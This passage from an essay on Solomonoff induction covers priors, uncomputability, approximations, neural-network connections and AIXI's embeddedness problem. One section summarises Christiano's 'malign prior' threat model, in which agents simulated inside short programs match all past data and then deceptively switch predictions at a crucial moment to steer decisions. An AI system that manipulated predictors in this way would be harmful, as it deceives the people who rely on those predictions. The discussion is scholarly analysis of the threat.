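Sterkenburg adds that the same predictors can be defined without favouring short programs. The usual definition feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine. Suppose instead that the coin gives 0 nine times out of ten. A program of twenty 0s then has weight 0.9^20, or about 0.12, while a program of five 1s has weight 0.1^5, or 0.00001. The longer program has about 12,000 times the weight of the shorter. Yet with suitable universal machines, these unfair coins define exactly the same class of predictors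 as fair ones, so the link between probability and length depends on how the predictors are defined.

He also notes that any prior can be made to look like a preference for simplicity by giving each hypothesis a code whose length is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. If someone gives the witch hypothesis a probability of 1/2, for example, its code is one bit long.

He argues that the substantial assumption is computability. The method is reliable if a computable process generates the data, but he finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature always works this way. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as Schervish knows, is not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

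A defender can still point out that the size of the loss bound depends on the weights, so someone who uses the universal prior will quickly learn a law with a short description. This is useful if the world is simple, but it gives no reason to think that it is.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* also contains a theorem that strengthens Legg's argument. Let w be any prior that a program can approximate from below, and let K(i) be the length of the shortest description of hypothesis i. Then for some constant c,

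w(i) ≤ c × 2^-K(i), for every i.

So no such prior can go on favouring complex hypotheses indefinitely, where a hypothesis's complexity is the length of its shortest description. The constant can be large only if the prior is itself complex. For example, a prior that gives probability 1/2 to a hypothesis whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits must itself take about 1,000 bits to describe.

Blaine gives a related example. Suppose a machine gives a one-bit program to the delusion that every observation will be a 1 with 99% probability, and a 200-bit program to a sensible rule that learns the frequency from the data. If half of the observations are 0s, the delusion falls behind the rule by more than two bits per observation, so about 100 observations overturn it. Preserving the delusion would require a machine that makes every better hypothesis extremely long, which would be hard to hide.

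These replies work better as a response to the objection that program length is an arbitrary measure than as a justification of the razor. They show that strange priors are complicated when complexity is measured on some reference machine, but a person can accept this and still doubt that the world is simple.

### Could the shortest programs mislead us?

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a more surprising worry when he argued that the universal prior is "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length.

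1. Some short programs compute whole universes from simple laws, and intelligent agents evolve in some of them.
2. Those agents might work out that decision-makers in other universes rely on the universal prior, and they might want to influence those decisions.
3. If the program's output depends on something the agents control, they can make it match everything a decision-maker has seen so far. At an important moment, they can switch to whatever prediction serves their purposes.
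4. Until that moment the program fits the data perfectly, so only its length counts against it.

The honest program, which simply computes our physics, can be longer than the agents' program, even though one would expect it to be much shorter. It also has to locate the observer, and an ordinary camera on an ordinary planet takes many bits to specify. The agents can put their output wherever it takes the fewest bits to describe. They can also ignore almost all observers and target the few whose predictions matter most. Suppose, with invented figures, that each universe's laws take 1,000 bits. If the honest program needs 300 more bits to find the camera, while the agents' program needs 50 for its output and 100 to pick a target, the agents' program is 150 bits shorter and has 2^150 times the weight.

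The bound on total loss gives little protection because it allows the whole loss to fall on a single prediction. A false prediction eliminates the program that made it, but the agents need only one false prediction if they time it well.

The argument has several weak points. Agents in different universes may want different things, and nobody knows whether their efforts would cancel out. The bit counts are guesses, and a commenter on a later post about the argument expects it to fail when someone tries to formalize it. The agents also need vast amounts of computation to reproduce our observations inside their own universe. Solomonoff induction does not penalize this computation or extra quantum worlds, but a practical version with a limit on running time might exclude the agents. The same commenter notes that any real robot would have to use an approximation, to which the argument may not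 apply.

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. Any reasoner that thinks powerful agents have strong reasons to simulate it may conclude that it is probably in a simulation and change its predictions accordingly. If so, replacing program length with another measure of simplicity would not remove the problem.

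Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical, gave the argument some credence in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Anything that predicts our universe is also part of it, but Solomonoff induction ignores this and gives no extra weight to worlds in which a computer is running the predictor. Agents inside a program could take it into account, which might give them an advantage over the honest hypothesis. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the argument works, but thinks a security-minded designer should expect someone to find a way to exploit the omission.

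## Can a method that cannot be computed be an ideal for real reasoners and AI systems?

*An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* gives two reasons why nobody can run the method. The introduction compares it to a cake recipe that calls for counting out half a cup of water one molecule at a time. Half a cup holds about 4 × 10^24 molecules, so the count would take impractically long, but it would end. The second reason, the halting problem, is more serious because no amount of time solves it.

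Suppose someone has run every program of up to 100 bits for a trillion years, and one 8-bit program is still running without having printed anything. It will add 1/256 to the total if it ever prints the data and nothing otherwise, and no general method can tell which will happen.

### Why no computable method could do the same job

One might hope for a cleverer method that recognises every computable pattern and still finishes its calculations. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that there is none. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Sterkenburg gives a short modern version of the argument, which takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it:

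1. Compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next bit.
2. If this is more than 1/2, make the next bit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
3. Add the new bit to the data and repeat.

Laplace's rule is a simple predictor that, after seeing k 1s in n bits, gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to another 1. Suppose each bit of a sequence is the one the rule considers less likely, or 1 if there is a tie. The rule first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then gives 2/3, so the next bit is 0. After that it gives 1/2 and 3/5, which produces another 1 and another 0. The resulting sequence, 101010..., is easy to continue, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

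We could fix the predictor by adding the hypothesis that the bits alternate, but the same three steps would then build a different sequence that the new version fails to predict. Each of these sequences is computable, because the steps are a program for printing it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does learn them all, so it cannot be computable, and no change to its design could make it computable without losing that ability.

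### How close can a computer get?

M(x), the universal prior's probability for the data x, is easier to approximate than the predictions made from it. It is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates that rise toward the true value and never fall. But the probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both terms can rise as the search finds more programs, so the ratio can go up or down. In the earlier example with programs A, B and C, a search that found B first would put the probability of a 1 at zero. Finding A would raise it to 80%, and finding C would lower it to 76%.

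Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable, meaning that no program can approximate them from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof. Suppose a program could. We could then write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, which must happen eventually because M learns to predict an unbroken run of 1s. We would then write a 0, return to 1s until the estimate passed 1/2 again, and so on. A program could print this sequence, so M should learn it. But whenever the next bit was a 0, M would give a 1 a probability above 1/2, so it would never learn the sequence, which is a contradiction.

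The predictions are only "limit computable", which means that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value. The estimates may get worse along the way, and there is no way to tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable, because an ideal that an ordinary computer cannot approximate is useless in practice.

M's predictions pass this test, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI fails it. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and a computer still refining its estimates of the two cannot tell a tie from a tiny difference. Another is that, when AIXI plans for an unlimited future, the usual definition of expected reward counts only futures in which the observations never stop. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable agent by changing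 that definition and accepting an expected reward within a small margin of the best.

Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability makes even M's predictions obtainable in practice. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. Nobody can carry out this procedure unless a computable rule decides when to stop, but with such a rule the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

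### Data that no program could print

Altair also writes that if the true hypothesis is uncomputable, Solomonoff induction "would converge to this sequence, but would never predict it exactly." This is not true of every uncomputable sequence. Applying Putnam's three steps to M itself produces a counterexample, which Leike and Hutter call the M-adversarial sequence. M never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit on every prediction and it never converges. No program can print this sequence, because M would have learned it if a program could.

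This example is also relevant to the assumption that nature is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the computable probability measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". They quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that if someone told him precisely what a machine could not do, he could build a machine to do it. They admit that this is not quite mathematically correct. The M-adversarial sequence is a counterexample, because it has a precise, one-line definition but no machine can print it. This does not show whether nature ever produces anything like it.

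M can even miss an obvious pattern if the data around it are uncomputable. Leike and Hutter's proof about M's predictions uses a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. A trivial program that gives 1/2 to each new bit and then copies it would predict every repeat correctly. M's total loss can exceed that program's by at most a constant, so M must do better than the program on the new bits to offset its losses on the repeats.

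Wei Dai describes a related puzzle in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. For any probability distribution P, consider the alphabetically first object to which P gives less than some tiny probability. Occam's razor seems to favour this object because its description is short, yet P gives it almost no probability. A reader replied that Solomonoff induction would not accept the phrase as a description, because nobody can compute the object from it. Dai answered that physics might be uncomputable in a way that would let someone build a device to find the object. Another reader thought such a device should change what we mean by "computable". Dai believes that any formal theory of induction would face a similar problem, so the puzzle is more an objection to the idea of a final theory than to Solomonoff's theory.

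### The gold standard

Altair replies to the problem of uncomputable data that nothing else could predict them either, since all known predictors are equivalent to Turing machines. The bound on log loss makes this defence more exact, because it shows that no computable predictor can beat M by more than a constant on any sequence. Over the first million bits of the M-adversarial sequence, M has a log loss of at least a million bits. A computable rival whose constant is 100 bits must therefore have a log loss of at least 999,900 bits, which is hardly better than flipping coins. Sterkenburg compares this argument to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which held that induction may fail but will succeed if any method can.

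The bound is impressive, but it compares M, which is not computable, with predictors that are. If we include every limit-computable predictor, Putnam's argument applies to this larger class too, and no predictor in it can match all the others. If we don't require computability at all, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to a mixture of all computable probability measures. That mixture also learns every computable pattern, and its probabilities add up to 1.

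Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, an ideal that nobody can meet can still be useful, as long as we can get closer to it. The cake recipe analogy relies on the same idea, since a measuring cup gives very nearly the right amount of water. But a cook knows roughly how far off a measuring cup can be, whereas someone who stops a calculation of M doesn't know how far off the result is.

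Sterkenburg credits a further difficulty to the philosopher Sven Neth, who pointed out in 2023 that two standard defenses of Solomonoff induction do not work together. When critics say that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, defenders answer that predictions based on different machines converge in the long run. They answer the objection that the method is uncomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations, but these approximations need not converge.

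Two predictors can see the same data from a computable process and never agree. For example, one predictor might use Laplace's rule, while another gives half its initial weight to that rule and half to the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with 1. On the sequence 101010..., the second predictor soon becomes almost certain of every bit, while Laplace's rule stays close to 1/2 forever. We could avoid such disagreements by allowing only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so we would be assuming more than that the world is computable.

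A defender might answer that M represents our real beliefs and that an approximation is only a way of reporting them. This would escape the dilemma, but the defender would then have to explain how a brain or a computer can hold beliefs that no computation could produce, and I know of no easy way to do that.

### Is every prediction method an approximation?

Altair writes that "technically, all prediction methods are approximations of Solomonoff induction" because Solomonoff induction tries every possibility. Sterkenburg agrees that one can describe any computable method this way, but he thinks this makes the description empty. For any such method, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that the machine has time to run only that method. By this standard, an almanac that forecasts rain every day approximates Solomonoff induction as well as the best weather model does.

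We can rule out the almanac by fixing a sensible machine and requiring the limits on computation to keep growing. But we would then have to justify the choice of machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine to another. We also can't use the theory to determine which approximation will predict better next year. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" That is a little harsh, since the mathematics also gives exact bounds on how much a mixture of hypotheses can lose. But those bounds hold for any mixture, including a small one that a computer can run.

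### What became of the approximations?

In 2012 Altair wrote that if fast and accurate approximations existed, "we would be well on our way to true AI". One of several candidates he named was Hutter's AIXI-tl, which always finishes because it considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t. It approximates AIXI, which chooses actions as well as making predictions. Altair says its running time doubles with every bit of data, but in Hutter's construction it doubles with every bit added to l. Raising l from 20 to 100 bits therefore multiplies the running time by about 10^24.

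Another candidate was Jürgen Schmidhuber's prior, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. It is much easier to calculate, but Altair warns that it may assume fast programs are more likely to be true. He also suggests testing random programs and using an evolutionary algorithm to improve those that come closest to the data.

The most capable AI systems since then have been neural networks that learn largely by predicting text. Altair was right that good prediction would matter a great deal and that the first powerful AI would not work by checking every program, but the progress did not come from the methods he listed.

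In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to connect neural networks directly with Solomonoff induction by training them to predict the output of random programs, run on universal machines with limits on computation. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction tasks. This shows that a network can learn a broad range of computable patterns from such data, though not all of them, because a trained network is itself a computable predictor.

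In their 2025 paper *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues tested whether networks are biased toward simple functions before any training. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a list of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. With seven inputs, there are 2^128 such functions. The researchers set a network's parameters at random many times and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^-K, where K is a measure of complexity based on how well a standard compression method, Lempel–Ziv, can shorten the function's table of outputs. The results changed little when the random parameters were drawn in other ways.

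The authors see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating Lempel–Ziv as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of pi, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated stretches, can hardly shorten them. Like every computable learner, these networks suit some kinds of data and not others, and Sterkenburg thinks researchers should study which kinds they suit. The experiment supports him, because it measured a preference for one particular sort of pattern.

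### Fast prediction and cryptography

An obvious remedy for uncomputability is to consider only programs that run within a time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what is known about this approach and presents a recent theorem. The theorem assumes that some fast algorithm can distinguish strings that a short, fast program prints from strings that no short program prints, however slow. Under that assumption, a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction can efficiently learn any source that a short, fast program describes, including sources that use randomness.

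The predictor divides the past into two parts. Candidate programs can read most of the history as reference material, and the predictor tries to extend only a short recent stretch. Without this division, the running time could grow exponentially with the length of the source's program.

The theorem requires far more data than the unlimited method does. Suppose the source has a 100-bit program and we want predictions within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90% of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the unlimited method needs about 100,000 observations, while the theorem requires about 10^13, even if each observation is a single bit. The paper lists closing this gap as an open problem.

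The assumption is a bigger obstacle. Modern cryptography relies on fast programs that turn a short secret key into a long string that looks random. The algorithm in the theorem would detect that a short program produced these strings, and so break the encryption. Goldberg and colleagues point out that learning tasks as general as this one are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures are true. A time limit makes the method computable, but probably leaves it too slow. Narrower tasks may still have fast solutions, which would fit with the success of neural networks on text and images.

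### A link to the geometry of neural networks

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects M with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics often applied to neural networks. The theory studies models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. It measures a model's simplicity by a "learning coefficient", which for ordinary models is half the number of parameters. Models with many equivalent settings can have a smaller coefficient and so behave as if they had fewer parameters.

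Troiani and Murfet build a single program that imitates a given Bayesian model. The program starts with the whole space of parameter settings and repeatedly picks a smaller cell at random, in proportion to the model's prior. It prints each new piece of data using the setting at the centre of the current cell. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in log probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to no more than π²/6, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's.

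Since M includes this program, M's loss can exceed the model's by at most a constant. For independent data that meet certain technical conditions, the model's loss is the loss of its best parameter setting plus about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of observations. An ordinary model with 10 parameters has a λ of 5, so the extra loss is about 100 bits after a million observations. With a λ of 2, it would be about 40 bits.

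The result is a theorem, with no experiments, and it gives only an upper limit on M's loss. The loss might be much lower because of some other program. So Troiani and Murfet have shown that M can benefit from the kind of simplicity that singular learning theory describes, but not that a trained neural network behaves like M.

### An agent outside its own world

AI-safety researchers have raised an objection to AIXI that would apply even if someone could compute AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program for the environment, which takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that AIXI receives. No hypothesis includes the process that chooses the actions. A real AI, however, runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, and that world can overheat, alter or destroy the hardware.

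Rob Bensinger developed this objection in "Solomonoff Cartesianism", a 2014 LessWrong post named after René Descartes's separation of mind from matter. In a standard example, an AIXI-like robot might drop an anvil on its own head. None of its hypotheses identify the crushed computer as itself, so it may have no special reason to avoid crushing it.

One reply is that the robot could learn from smaller injuries. If damage to its cameras has always led to poor observations and low rewards, short programs will predict that more damage would be worse. This could work for gradual harm, but the robot can never learn from its own complete destruction. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter suggested treating the probability missing from a semimeasure as the chance of death. This lets the agent represent the end of its observations, but it still doesn't give the agent the information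 that it is a physical object.

AIXI also cannot represent an exact copy of itself, because all its hypotheses are lower semicomputable and Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not even limit computable. Computable versions have a similar problem, because a program that uses all its time to make a decision has none left to simulate itself making it. In "Failures of an embodied AIXI", another LessWrong post from 2014, the MIRI researcher Nate Soares discussed agents of this type in situations where the outcome depends on the machine's internal workings as well as its actions. Hypotheses that connect only actions with observations are poorly suited to such cases.

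Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, assumes a reasoner with limited computation. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will print, and revises them as it computes for longer, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it at limited risk. The method is computable, though far too slow for practical use. It lets a reasoner be uncertain about the results of its own future calculations, whereas Solomonoff induction takes those results for granted.
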